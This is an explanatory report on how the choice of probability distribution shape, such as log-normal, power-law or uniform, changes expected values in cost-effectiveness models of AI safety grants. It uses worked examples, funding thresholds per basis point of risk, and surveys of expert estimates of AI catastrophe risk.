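# Heavy-tailed distributions in cost-effectiveness models of AI safety funding

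## What is a cost-effectiveness model of AI safety funding, and where do probability distributions enter it?

A cost-effectiveness model of AI safety funding is a calculation that estimates how much good a sum of money does when a funder spends it on lowering the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The money may pay for technical research, for the training of new researchers or for work on policy. Nobody can count disasters that did not happen, so modellers build the estimate from smaller uncertain quantities, the model's inputs. Most models use some version of this chain:

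benefit per dollar = (probability of an AI catastrophe × share of that probability that the money removes × value at stake) ÷ cost

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive has a probability of 5%, and a $100 million programme cuts that probability by one-thousandth, to 4.995%. The expected number of lives saved is eight billion times 0.005%, or 400,000, at $250 each. That number is an average. In nearly every case the programme makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and in a very few cases it saves everyone.

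*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies much the same chain to a whole country's economy. In his rough version, Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending (a 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01% in relative terms), a 1% risk of extinction, and the value of an average American's remaining life, which he puts at 180 years of consumption. The product is 1.8%, roughly the share of national income that would be worth spending even if future generations were given no weight.

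### Units and funding thresholds

A modeller can stop at different points along the chain, and the unit of the answer depends on where. The first two inputs and the cost are enough for a figure in basis points of risk per billion dollars, where a basis point is 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000. The invented programme removes half a basis point for $100 million, which is five basis points per billion dollars, or $200 million per basis point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a smaller unit, the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential risk; a hundred of them make a basis point. ("Existential risk" covers human extinction and, in most definitions, other permanent disasters such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship.)

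Multiplying the risk reduction per dollar by the value at stake gives lives or healthy life-years saved per dollar, which a funder can compare with the figures for malaria nets or vaccines. Models of training programmes often estimate only research years per million dollars, with each year weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. This figure is easier to check against evidence, but it doesn't show how much risk a year of research removes, and it excludes the work of lobbyists and officials.

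Funders want these numbers because they have to choose between grants whose effects they cannot test. NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world. He wrote the review on commission from SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before he published it. He recommends that funders estimate intermediate results and look for threshold prices per basis point, one below which a grant is clearly worth making and another above which it clearly is not. He acknowledges how subjective the work is, and warns that modellers who push it far enough may stop trusting their own estimates.

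The thresholds NunoSempere collected from other people vary widely. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using calculation to do good, asked what a one-basis-point (0.01%) reduction in risk was worth, one person answered $100 million to $1 billion, based on gut feeling about existing grants. Another answer was $3.5 billion, and NunoSempere's own at the time was more than $70 billion. The foundation Open Philanthropy had used a figure equivalent to $20 billion. The review also takes the default settings of a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts them to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. That looks like a mistake, because 0.6% is 60 basis points, which gives $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

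Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Some ask what the survival of the world is worth, valuing each year of life at $50,000 or $100,000. Others ask what price would make a grant as good as saving lives through global health charities, at about $5,000 a life. Still others ask how cheaply the best available grants reduce risk, and would pay no more than that. NunoSempere compares the choice to buying headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to him, but it would be foolish to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500. On his account, a funder choosing among grants against existential risk should look for the cheapest basis point of risk reduction; the comparison with health charities matters to a funder who might leave the field.

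That alternative use of the money is the benchmark, and the choice of benchmark alone can determine whether a programme counts as cost-effective. Jones values a life at $10 million, as American agencies do when they set safety rules. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) objects that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less. A programme that saves lives for $1 million each is easily cost-effective by Jones's benchmark but far from it by GiveWell's.

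NunoSempere proposes three thresholds of his own:

- His ambitious threshold is about $5.4 million per basis point. He assumes that funders concerned with existential risk hold $3 billion to $15 billion and face a total risk of 7% to 30%, and that spending everything to remove all of it would be a good bargain. A grant that beats this price deserves enthusiastic funding.
- His upper limit is about $3 billion. He imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and brings a risk of 100% down to zero. A grant that costs more per basis point than this should be refused.
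- His remaining threshold is the price of ordinary technical safety research, somewhere from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. A grant that beats it deserves funding. He guesses that the whole AI safety community has removed 0.01% to 2% of existential risk, and divides the cost of its 300 to 10,000 members' work by that. He prefers this to modelling one researcher, whose effect would be too small a number for anyone to have intuitions about.

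### Means, medians and simulation

Every input in these calculations has a wide range of possible values. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, while the mean was above 10%. A single number would hide that disagreement, so modellers give each input a probability distribution, which describes the values it might take and how likely each is.

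The mean and median of a distribution can be far apart. Suppose that a grant has five equally likely results and removes 1, 2, 3, 4 or 90 units of risk. The median is 3, because the result is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities, which here is 100 ÷ 5, or 20. Four of the five results are below the mean. If the best result were 990 instead of 90, the mean would rise to 200 and the median would still be 3. A funder who makes many independent grants and wants the largest total effect will normally go by the mean, and so has to consider how large the best result could be.

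Modellers usually also report a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. One value in twenty lies above it, but the interval doesn't show how far above.

Modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to carry whole distributions through the chain. The computer draws a random value for every input, with likely values coming up more often, then puts the values through the formula and stores the answer. It repeats this thousands of times. The average of the stored answers estimates the expected value, and sorting them gives the median and the 90% interval. Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, works this way and generates 5,000 samples for a distribution with fixed parameters, according to its *Distributions* page. That is plenty for a median, but an outcome with a one in 10,000 chance will be absent from about 61% of such runs, and in those runs the simulated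 mean will not reflect it.

Multiplying all the low ends together, then all the high ends, instead of running the simulation exaggerates the uncertainty, because independent inputs seldom all come out low or all high at once. For example, suppose two independent log-normal inputs (described below) each have a 90% interval whose top is 100 times its bottom. Multiplying the ends gives a range whose top is 10,000 times its bottom, but for the true 90% interval of the product, that ratio is about 670. The product of independent inputs is still wider, in ratio terms, than any one of them, so NunoSempere overstates the narrowing when he writes that multiplying many wide distributions often produces narrower ones.

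A modeller can't always get the average answer by putting the average of each input into the formula. This works for a product of independent inputs, because the mean of the product is then the product of the means. It fails when high values of one input tend to go with high values of another, and for most formulas more complicated than a product. Jones's central values imply that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income a year. When he let the inputs vary around those values in ten million simulations, the average was 8.1%, partly because the best amount was zero in a third of the runs.

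Division causes the same problem, and funding thresholds often involve division. Suppose a $100 million grant is equally likely to remove one basis point of risk or four. Dividing the cost by the average reduction, 2.5 basis points, gives $40 million per basis point. Averaging the two possible costs per basis point, $100 million and $25 million, gives $62.5 million, which is also correct but is an average of a different quantity.

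Such figures can differ widely, as they do in NunoSempere's threshold for technical safety research. His table gives a median price of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of $93.8 billion, which is about 3,500 times higher and far above the top of his own range. The same table gives a mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, equivalent to a price of about $7.4 million per basis point. The gap probably arises because the price is calculated by dividing by the risk removed, which can be very close to zero, so a few draws produce extremely high prices. The standard deviation in the table is about $70 trillion, so even a million draws would leave an error of about $70 billion in the mean. His two other thresholds are less extreme, but the $5.4 million is a mean, while the $3 billion upper limit is a median with a corresponding mean of $6.6 billion.

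### Five distributions

The rest of this report mostly uses five distribution shapes. In the table, ln is the natural logarithm, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a quantity Y that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Distribution | Formula | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from a to b | density = 1 / (b − a) | (a + b) / 2 | (a + b) / 2 |
| Log-uniform, from a to b | density = 1 / (x ln(b/a)) | √(ab) | (b − a) / ln(b/a) |
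| Log-normal | X = e^Y | e^μ | e^(μ + σ²/2) |
| Power-law (Pareto), from m upwards | chance of exceeding x = (m/x)^α | m × 2^(1/α) | αm / (α − 1) if α is above 1; otherwise infinite |
| Logit-normal | X = 1 / (1 + e^(−Y)) | 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)) | no simple formula; a computer finds it numerically |

If a train runs every ten minutes and a passenger arrives without checking the timetable, their wait follows a uniform distribution, meaning every length from zero to ten minutes is equally likely.

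A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a value between 1 and 100 is as likely to fall below 10 as above it. It suits a quantity whose limits are known but whose order of magnitude within them is not. Numbers picked at random from a newspaper, such as prices, populations and distances, roughly follow this distribution, which is why about 30% of them begin with the digit 1.

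A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* gives rainfall and pollutant concentration as examples, and Oracle's *Lognormal Distribution* adds pay scales and property prices. The mean is always finite and exceeds the median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. That factor is 1.6 when σ is 1 and 90 when σ is 3. Analytica also gives the usual theoretical reason for choosing a log-normal, which is that the product of many independent positive quantities with the same distribution tends towards one. This argument does not strictly apply to the chain for AI safety, which is a product of only three or four factors with different distributions.

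City populations are the standard example of a power law. Roughly half as many cities have more than two million people as have more than one million, and the number roughly halves again each time the threshold doubles. The tail exponent, α, measures how fast the tail falls. Doubling the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, so α is near 1 for cities.

Probabilities and shares need a distribution that stops at 1. In a logit-normal distribution, the logarithm of the odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) follows a bell curve. Voter turnout across districts could be modelled this way, since no district can exceed 100%. When a probability is very small, its odds are almost equal to it, so a logit-normal centred on tiny values looks much like a log-normal until the values approach 1. Many modellers use the beta distribution for the same purpose.

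A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. In an exponential tail, this probability shrinks by the same proportion with each fixed increase in value. For example, if an exponential distribution and a power law with α = 2 both have a mean of 1, the exponential exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and the power law once in 400. They exceed 20 about once in 485 million draws and once in 1,600, respectively. Log-normal and power-law distributions are both heavy-tailed, although the log-normal's tail eventually falls faster than any power law's. Uniform, log-uniform and logit-normal distributions are bounded, meaning they have a largest possible value, so they are not heavy-tailed, however skewed they are.

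The mean of a power law becomes infinite at α = 1. With α = 2, values between 20 and 40 contribute half as much to the mean as values between 10 and 20, and each further doubling halves the contribution again, so the total is finite. With α = 1, every doubling contributes the same amount, so the total grows without limit. A simulation of such an input still produces an average, but it keeps drifting upwards, with occasional jumps, as the number of draws grows.

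### How a stated range acquires a shape

Modellers rarely know which of these shapes an input has. They usually have a range, either their own or an expert's. *Determining distribution parameters from quantiles* (Cook, 2010) explains that statisticians ask for a range because most people have a feel for an average, but fewer understand variance, especially when a distribution is lopsided. People find it easier to name a value that the quantity has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

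Two such values are enough to fix a log-normal. For a 90% interval from a to b, Cook's method sets the median to √(ab) and σ to ln(b/a) ÷ 3.29. Cook also shows how to fit normal, Cauchy, Weibull, gamma and inverse gamma distributions to a pair of percentiles. The expert's two values therefore don't determine which family to use, and one of these families, the Cauchy, has no mean.

The shape of a distribution often depends on the software. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, typing "2 to 10" creates a log-normal with that 90% interval. Its documentation describes the notation as a convenience, since log-normals are common in practice. Guesstimate's *Input Types* page offers a normal, a uniform or a log-normal for a typed range, and users have to specify any other shape by name. The endpoints mark a 90% interval for the normal and the log-normal, but the smallest and largest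 possible values for the uniform. An entry of "1 to 100" has a mean of 50.5 as a uniform and about 26.6 as a log-normal. As a normal, it also has a mean of 50.5, but nearly 5% of its draws are negative, which makes no sense for a number of lives or dollars.

When software leaves the choice of distribution open, modelers choose by habit. NunoSempere's notes on method advise finding a rough lower and upper bound and then fitting "a suitable distribution", often a log-normal for an unbounded quantity and a beta for a probability. *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, Vivarium Research's guide for people who simulate public health, adds a check. It considers a log-normal for a published estimate when the central value is close to √(ab), the geometric mean of the interval's ends. If an expert gives a range of 1 to 100, a best guess of 10 would pass this check, but a best guess of 50 would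 not. The check covers only the middle of the distribution, so an expert's estimate can pass even if the expert never thought about values above 100.

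## How much does the expected value change when only the shape of a distribution changes?

The change in expected value depends mainly on the width of the 90% interval. Four common shapes that share an interval of 1 to 10 have means between 4.0 and 5.5, so a modeller can use any of them without much harm. When the interval is 1 to 1,000, three of the means are 191, 287 and 500, and the fourth is infinite.

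### Four shapes with the same interval

For a fair comparison, each distribution should put 5% of its probability below the lower end of the interval, a, and 5% above the upper end, b.

For an interval of 1 to 1,000, Cook's method gives a log-normal with a median of 31.6 and a σ of 2.1, so its mean is 31.6 × e^(2.1²/2), or about 287.

A log-uniform distribution is flat on a logarithmic scale. The expert's interval of 1 to 1,000 covers the middle 90% of that scale, so the distribution's limits lie outside it, at 0.68 and 1,468. The mean is (1,468 − 0.68) ÷ ln(1,468/0.68), or 191. A modeller who mistakes 1 and 1,000 for the limits gets a mean of 145.

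The uniform distribution has a mean of 500.5, halfway between the two given values, whether those values are percentiles or limits. If they are percentiles, the distribution extends down to −54.5.

A power law with minimum m and tail exponent α has its 5th percentile at a and its 95th at b when (m/a)^α = 0.95 and (m/b)^α = 0.05. Dividing the first equation by the second gives (b/a)^α = 19, so α = ln 19 ÷ ln(b/a). If the percentiles are 1 and 10, α is 1.28 and the mean is 4.4. If they are 1 and 1,000, α is 0.43, and the mean is infinite because α is below 1.

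| 90% interval | Log-normal mean | Log-uniform mean | Power-law mean | Uniform mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 1 to 100 | 26.6 | 25.1 | infinite | 50.5 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 287 | 191 | infinite | 500 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 5,040 | 1,630 | infinite | 5,000 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 6.8 million | 140,000 | infinite | 500,000 |

Although the log-normal has a heavy tail and the uniform has none, the uniform has the higher mean until the interval spans a factor of nearly 10,000. With an interval of 1 to 1,000, the uniform gives a 50% chance of a value above 500, while the log-normal gives about 9%. Few experts who say "1 to 1,000" mean to give values above 500 a 50% chance. A modeller who replaces a log-normal with a uniform to be cautious about extreme values will therefore usually raise the estimate.

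In the bottom row, the log-normal's mean is nearly seven times the top of its interval. A log-normal's mean exceeds the top of its interval whenever the interval spans a factor of more than about 50,000. The mean is still finite, but more than 95% of the distribution lies below it.

### When a power law's mean becomes infinite

A power law that matches a 90% interval from a to b has α = ln 19 ÷ ln(b/a), where 19 is 95% divided by 5%. Its mean is therefore infinite when b is at least 19 times a, because α is then 1 or less. The mean rises steeply as the interval approaches that width, from 4.4 for an interval of 1 to 10, to 11.9 for 1 to 15, and 52 for 1 to 18.

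Intervals in this field are often much wider than that. NunoSempere's price range for technical safety research, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, spans a factor of almost 700.

A pure power law can be an odd reading of an expert's estimate. Its density is highest at the smallest possible value and falls from there, so with an interval of 1 to 1,000 its median is only 4.5, which an expert whose best guess was 30 would reject. Other distributions have a power-law tail and an ordinary middle. One is the log-logistic, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a logistic curve, similar to a bell curve but with slightly thicker tails. For 1 to 1,000, it has the same 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile as the log-normal, but its mean is infinite. A log-logistic has an infinite mean when the 95th percentile is at least 361 (19 squared) times the 5th, compared with 19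 times for a pure power law.

Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin show in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2025) that distributions can pass exactly through an expert's stated percentiles and still differ in their tails. For percentiles of 1, 31.6 and 1,000, one family they discuss includes both a log-normal and a log-logistic distribution. They describe the log-logistic's tails as "slightly heavier".

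Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking the expert for another percentile further out. If the expert's answer is higher than the fitted distribution implies, the analyst should move to a shape with a heavier tail. For an interval of 1 to 1,000, the value with a 1% chance of being exceeded is:

- about 1,040 for the uniform
- 1,360 for the log-uniform
- 4,200 for the log-normal
- 6,900 for the log-logistic
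- 44,000 for the power law

An expert could probably choose between 1,360 and 44,000. Anyone is much less likely to be able to tell 4,200 from 6,900 as the one-in-100 value of something nobody has measured, and here that difference separates a mean of 287 from an infinite one. The extra question can rule out some shapes, but it can't always establish that the mean is finite.

The mean can also depend heavily on the distribution's shape when the quartiles are close together. *Getting Started with SHELF*, a guide to software for eliciting expert judgements, describes two experts who agree that a quantity between 0 and 100 has quartiles of 25, 30 and 40. The best-fitting distribution is a log Student-t, but the guide suggests that a beta would be adequate and has the right limits. The fitted beta in *SHELF overview* has a mean of about 32. The log Student-t has no upper limit, and its mean is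 infinite because even its logarithm has a power-law tail. The known limit of 100 rules out the log Student-t here, although it fits the quartiles better.

With enough data, an analyst can estimate the tail instead of assuming it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *making better estimates with scarce information*, Vasco Grilo quotes the economist David Roodman on geomagnetic storms. A published estimate assumed that storms follow a power law and put the chance of one as large as the 1859 Carrington event at about 12% per decade. Roodman fitted the largest storms since 1957 with a broader family of tails that includes power laws, and the fit did not move towards a power law. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or of grants that prevented them.

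### What a cap does

A modeller who wants to keep a power law but needs a finite expected value can impose a cap. Grilo describes two ways to cap a log-normal, and both work for any shape. The modeller can discard every draw above the cap, which truncates the distribution, or set those draws equal to the cap. The table shows the results for an interval of 1 to 1,000.

| Cap | Power law, draws above cap discarded | Power law, draws above cap set to cap | Log-normal, draws above cap discarded |
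|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 140 | 326 | 213 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 4,600 | 286 |
| 100 million | 27,500 | 64,400 | 287 |
| None | infinite | infinite | 287 |

The log-normal's mean hardly changes once the cap reaches a million. The power law's mean grows roughly 14-fold each time the cap rises 100-fold, without limit. About 73% of the power law's capped mean comes from values within a factor of ten of the cap, so the result depends mostly on the modeller's choice of cap and little on the expert's interval of 1 to 1,000.

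The two capping methods also give expected values that differ by a factor of about 2.3, so a model's description needs to state which one it uses. Discarding draws above the cap changes the interval slightly. With a cap of 10,000, the chance of a value above 1,000 falls from 5% to 3.2%. Setting those draws equal to the cap leaves the interval unchanged but gives the cap itself a noticeable probability, 1.9% in this case.

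Some caps are well justified. For instance, no grant can remove more than 100% of a risk. Caps are a problem when no real-world limit determines them and the modeller picks a round number, because raising the cap from 1 million to 100 million looks minor in a list of assumptions but multiplies the result by 14.

### Where a log-normal's mean comes from

A log-normal's mean, though finite, can still depend mostly on values that an expert never considered. To see why, write the quantity as e^(μ + σz), where z follows a standard bell curve. The mean is the integral of e^(μ + σz) times the bell curve's density, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Completing the square gives

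σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The σ²/2 term comes out of the integral as the constant factor e^(σ²/2). The remaining integral is the area under a bell curve centred on σ instead of 0, which is 1. So the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or e^(σ²/2) times the median.

The same step gives the share of the mean that comes from the top 1% of values, which are those with z above 2.33. That share is the area above 2.33 under the bell curve centred on σ. It grows with σ because the curve shifts to the right.

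| σ | Top of 90% interval ÷ bottom | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean falls | Share of the mean from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.6 | 69th | 9% |
| 2.1 | 1,000 | 9.1 | 85th | 41% |
| 3 | 19,300 | 90 | 93rd | 75% |

For an interval of 1 to 1,000, 41% of the mean comes from values above 4,200. The expert gave no direct information about those values, so their probabilities come from fitting a log-normal to the two lower percentiles the expert gave.

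Because σ is squared in the exponent, the mean is also sensitive to what the expert meant by a range. In the discussion under *making better estimates with scarce information*, its author worries that a log-normal's mean depends on the confidence level the modeller attaches to the range, which is often a subjective choice. The effect is large when the range is wide. If 1 to 1,000 is a 95% interval, the log-normal's mean is about 149. The mean rises to about 287 if it is a 90% interval, and to about 1,195 if it is an 80% interval. Grilo advises trying the narrowest and widest reasonable intervals to see how much the mean varies.

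This matters because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In this example, if an expert's 90% range covers only 80% of the possibilities, the expert has understated the mean fourfold, even if the quantity is log-normal.

### Products of several inputs

A model can have an extremely lopsided result even when none of its inputs looks extreme. When a model multiplies independent log-normal inputs, the product is also log-normal, and the variance of its logarithm (σ²) is the sum of the inputs' σ² values. Three inputs that each have a 90% interval of 1 to 100 have a σ of 1.4 each, so their product has a σ of 1.4 × √3, or about 2.4. The product's median is 1,000 and its mean is about 18,900. The top 1% of values contribute 18% of each input's mean, but 54% of the product's.

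A power-law input has a different effect, because it sets the tail of the whole product. The relevant result is Breiman's theorem, which also has uses in insurance mathematics. Suppose that X has a power-law tail with exponent α, and that Y is an independent positive input with a sufficiently light tail. Then for very large values of x:

chance that X × Y exceeds x ≈ (mean of Y^α) × chance that X exceeds x

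So Y multiplies the probability of extreme results by a constant without changing the exponent. According to *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector and its applications* (2024), Breiman first stated the theorem for exponents from 0 to 1, the range in which a power law's mean is normally infinite. The version in *The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix* (2016) covers any positive exponent if Y raised to some power slightly greater than α has a finite mean. Log-normal and bounded inputs always meet this condition.

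For example, suppose the power law with an interval of 1 to 1,000 is multiplied by an independent log-normal Y with an interval of 1 to 10. The mean of Y^α is about 1.7, so the product exceeds any very large value about 1.7 times as often as the power law does alone. The exponent α is still 0.43 and the mean is still infinite. Multiplying by more independent log-normal inputs would change the 1.7 but not the exponent.

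Multiplying values drawn from this power law by a small probability elsewhere in the chain still leaves the mean infinite. A probability of one in a thousand reduces the chance of exceeding a given large value only 19-fold.

If two inputs have power-law tails with different exponents, the tail of their product has the smaller exponent, which belongs to the heavier tail. If the exponents are equal, the product has that same exponent, as *Homogeneous mappings of regularly varying vectors* (2019) notes for independent inputs. A modeller looking for the source of an enormous mean should therefore start with the input that has the heaviest tail, even if the rest of its range looks modest.

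### When the shape makes no difference

The shape of an input's distribution does not affect the expected value if the modeller already knows the input's mean, the result is linear in that input (each unit increase changes the result by the same amount), and the input is independent of the others. The basic chain for AI safety is linear in each input if the cost is fixed, so only the means of its independent inputs affect the expected benefit per dollar. If an expert said that an input averages 287, then a log-normal, a uniform and a power law with that mean would all give the same expected value. The large differences in the earlier tables arise because experts state ranges, and the mean that the modeller calculates from each range depends on the shape.

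Grilo points out that a modeller who enters single numbers into the chain has to make sure they are means. People often summarise a log-normal by the geometric mean of two percentiles. This gives the median, which is below the mean, so they underestimate the result.

Asking experts for means directly would avoid the conversion, but they would still have to judge how large the highest values are. For a quantity with a σ of 2.1, the top 1% of values contribute two-fifths of the mean. A modeller can at least show experts the mean that each shape implies and ask which is believable.

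Expected value is no longer linear when a model divides by an uncertain input. For a log-normal input Y, the mean of 1/Y is e^(σ²) times larger than 1 divided by the mean of Y. Experiments in *making better estimates with scarce information* agree with this formula. Dividing by a single number makes the result 4.3% too low when the top of the input's interval is twice the bottom, and 39% too low when it is ten times the bottom. With an interval of 1 to 1,000, the result would be too low by a factor of 82. In the post's estimate of the number of habitable planets in the galaxy, dividing by a single number gives 100 million, while the full distributions give a mean of 3.5 billion and a median of 220 million.

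The shape of the distributions also affects the expected value when the inputs depend on each other. If two log-normal inputs have σ values of 1 and 2, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of their product is e^(0.5 × 1 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times the product of their means. Such a correlation could arise if money removed a larger share of the risk in worlds where the risk was high.

### A worked grant

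An invented grant shows what these differences do to a funding decision. It costs $10 million, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The modeller has two uncertain inputs and treats them as independent:

- The probability of catastrophe has a 90% interval of 1% to 30%. As a log-normal, it has a median of 5.5% and a mean of 9.3%.
- The share of that probability that the grant removes has a 90% interval of one in 10 million to one in 10,000 (10^-7 to 10^-4).

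A log-normal distribution is not strictly valid for a probability because it can exceed 100%, as about one draw in 400 does here. Setting those draws to 100% lowers the mean from 9.3% to 9.2%, so the error in this case is small.

The interval for the share removed spans a factor of 1,000, so the shape of its distribution matters much more. The calculation multiplies 8 billion by 9.3% and by the mean share removed, then divides the $10 million cost by the result. With a log-normal distribution for the share, this gives about 21,400 lives, or $466 per life. The table shows the results for the other shapes, with power-law draws above the cap discarded.

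| Shape of the share removed | Mean share removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.0019% | 14,300 | $700 |
| Log-normal | 0.0029% | 21,400 | $466 |
| Uniform | 0.0050% | 37,400 | $267 |
| Power law with a cap of 1% | 0.0052% | 39,200 | $255 |
| Power law with a cap of 100% | 0.073% | 548,000 | $18 |

A modeller who enters the median of both inputs instead of their full distributions estimates that the grant saves about 1,390 lives, at $7,200 each. That is worse than the funder's best alternative if the alternative saves a life for $5,000, an illustrative benchmark. With means instead of medians, the grant beats the benchmark by a factor of at least 7 under every shape in the table, so the choice of shape doesn't affect whether the grant meets this benchmark.

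The shape would determine whether the grant passed a stricter benchmark. If the alternative saved a life for $300, the grant would pass with a uniform or either power-law distribution and fail with a log-normal or log-uniform one. The shape would also matter to a funder ranking this grant against others, because the cost per life varies 38-fold across the table.

In the log-normal version, only about 44% of draws beat the $5,000 benchmark, and the top 1% account for half of the expected lives saved. A funder who accepts the $466 figure is therefore relying heavily on a small chance that both the danger and the grant's effect are much greater than their medians.

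The $18 figure is the least believable. It depends on about a one in 600 chance that a single $10 million grant removes more than a tenth of the total risk of AI catastrophe, and such outcomes account for almost three-quarters of the expected lives saved. Under the log-normal, that chance is about one in 2.5 million. Both distributions match the expert's stated interval, so the funder has to judge directly how likely a grant is to have so large an effect.

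## Which inputs to an AI safety model can have heavy tails, and which cannot?

Of the three main inputs, only the value at stake can have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The probability of catastrophe and the share of that risk that funding removes cannot exceed 1. Experts' ranges for the probability already reach close to 1, so values above those ranges can't raise its mean much. The limit constrains the mean share removed much less, because a plausible range for one grant may end at one in 10,000, and values between that and 1 can still account for most of the mean.

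### The probability of catastrophe

Suppose an expert gives a 90% interval of 0.1% to 50% for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A log-normal with that interval has a median of 2.2% and a mean of 13.3%. About 2.2% of its draws are above 1, which is impossible for a probability, and they account for 45% of the mean. Setting those draws to 1 lowers the mean to 9.5%. A logit-normal with the same interval stays below 1 and has a mean of 10.4%, calculated by numerical integration. A log-uniform with the same interval has a mean of 10.2%.

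These three valid versions agree closely because values above the 95th percentile, which have a combined probability of 5% and cannot exceed 1, can add at most five percentage points to the mean. Any distribution that fits this interval has a mean between 2.6% and 50%. An unbounded quantity whose interval spans the same factor of 500 could have an arbitrarily large or even infinite mean.

Surveys of experts support a fairly high mean. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the group published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that when asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave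 a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. The median doubled between the two rounds, while the mean, which a funder would use, rose by about an eighth.

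Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 round replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. Other groups give very different answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard had a mean of 50.5% before the event began, while IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 17, which is a serious disagreement but small compared with those that the other inputs allow. A funder who starts from the researchers' mean of 18.3% could raise it by a factor of at most 5.5, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

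A modeller who instead asks a chatbot for the range will get one much too narrow to represent expert opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same survey question. Their median estimate was also 10%, but the middle 90% of their estimates ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%.

The definition of catastrophe can matter more than the choice of expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practice did not change, but the threshold for catastrophe could be as low as one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A modeller who multiplied such a probability by eight billion lives could overstate expected deaths by a factor of up to 8,000. The AI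 Impacts question has a milder version of this problem, because people could permanently lose power without everyone dying.

### Means and typical values

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry to a 2022 essay contest, argued that most people overestimate the risk from AI because they ignore how their own uncertainty is distributed. Its headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%. The contest's sponsor, a grant-making foundation called the Future Fund, had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its strategy.

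Bates started from a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps. They include that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and that a power-seeking AI disempowers nearly all of humanity. Bates asked 42 readers of three websites, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree, for the probability of each step given the ones before it. To simulate one forecast, he picked a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, which usually came from different people. He repeated this 5,000 times.

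Just over half the simulated forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about 5% put it at 50% or more. The forecasts skew low because each is a product of several probabilities. One low probability makes the product small, and the others can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. If five steps each have a probability of 60% and a sixth has 5%, the product is 0.4%. Raising one of the 60% probabilities to 100% only brings the product to 0.6%.

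The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. Bates averaged the logarithms of the forecasts' odds and converted the result back into a probability, which gives a figure close to a typical forecast. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%. Several readers replied that a funder needs the ordinary mean, which is correct for calculating a grant's expected benefit. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The geometric mean of the odds is then about 1.6%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%, so an insurer that based its premiums on 1.6% would pay out, on average, more than six times what it collected.

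The typical value also depends heavily on a few low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, his headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Picking each step's answer from a different person also lowered the ordinary mean. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the mean was 17.3%. The gap arises because some people are optimistic at every step and others are consistently pessimistic. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps 20% and a pessimist gives each 95%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of 0.006% and 73.5%, with a mean of 36.8%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 3.6%. Linking the steps differently therefore changed the mean by a factor of ten in this example, whereas the choice between valid shapes for the total barely changed it.

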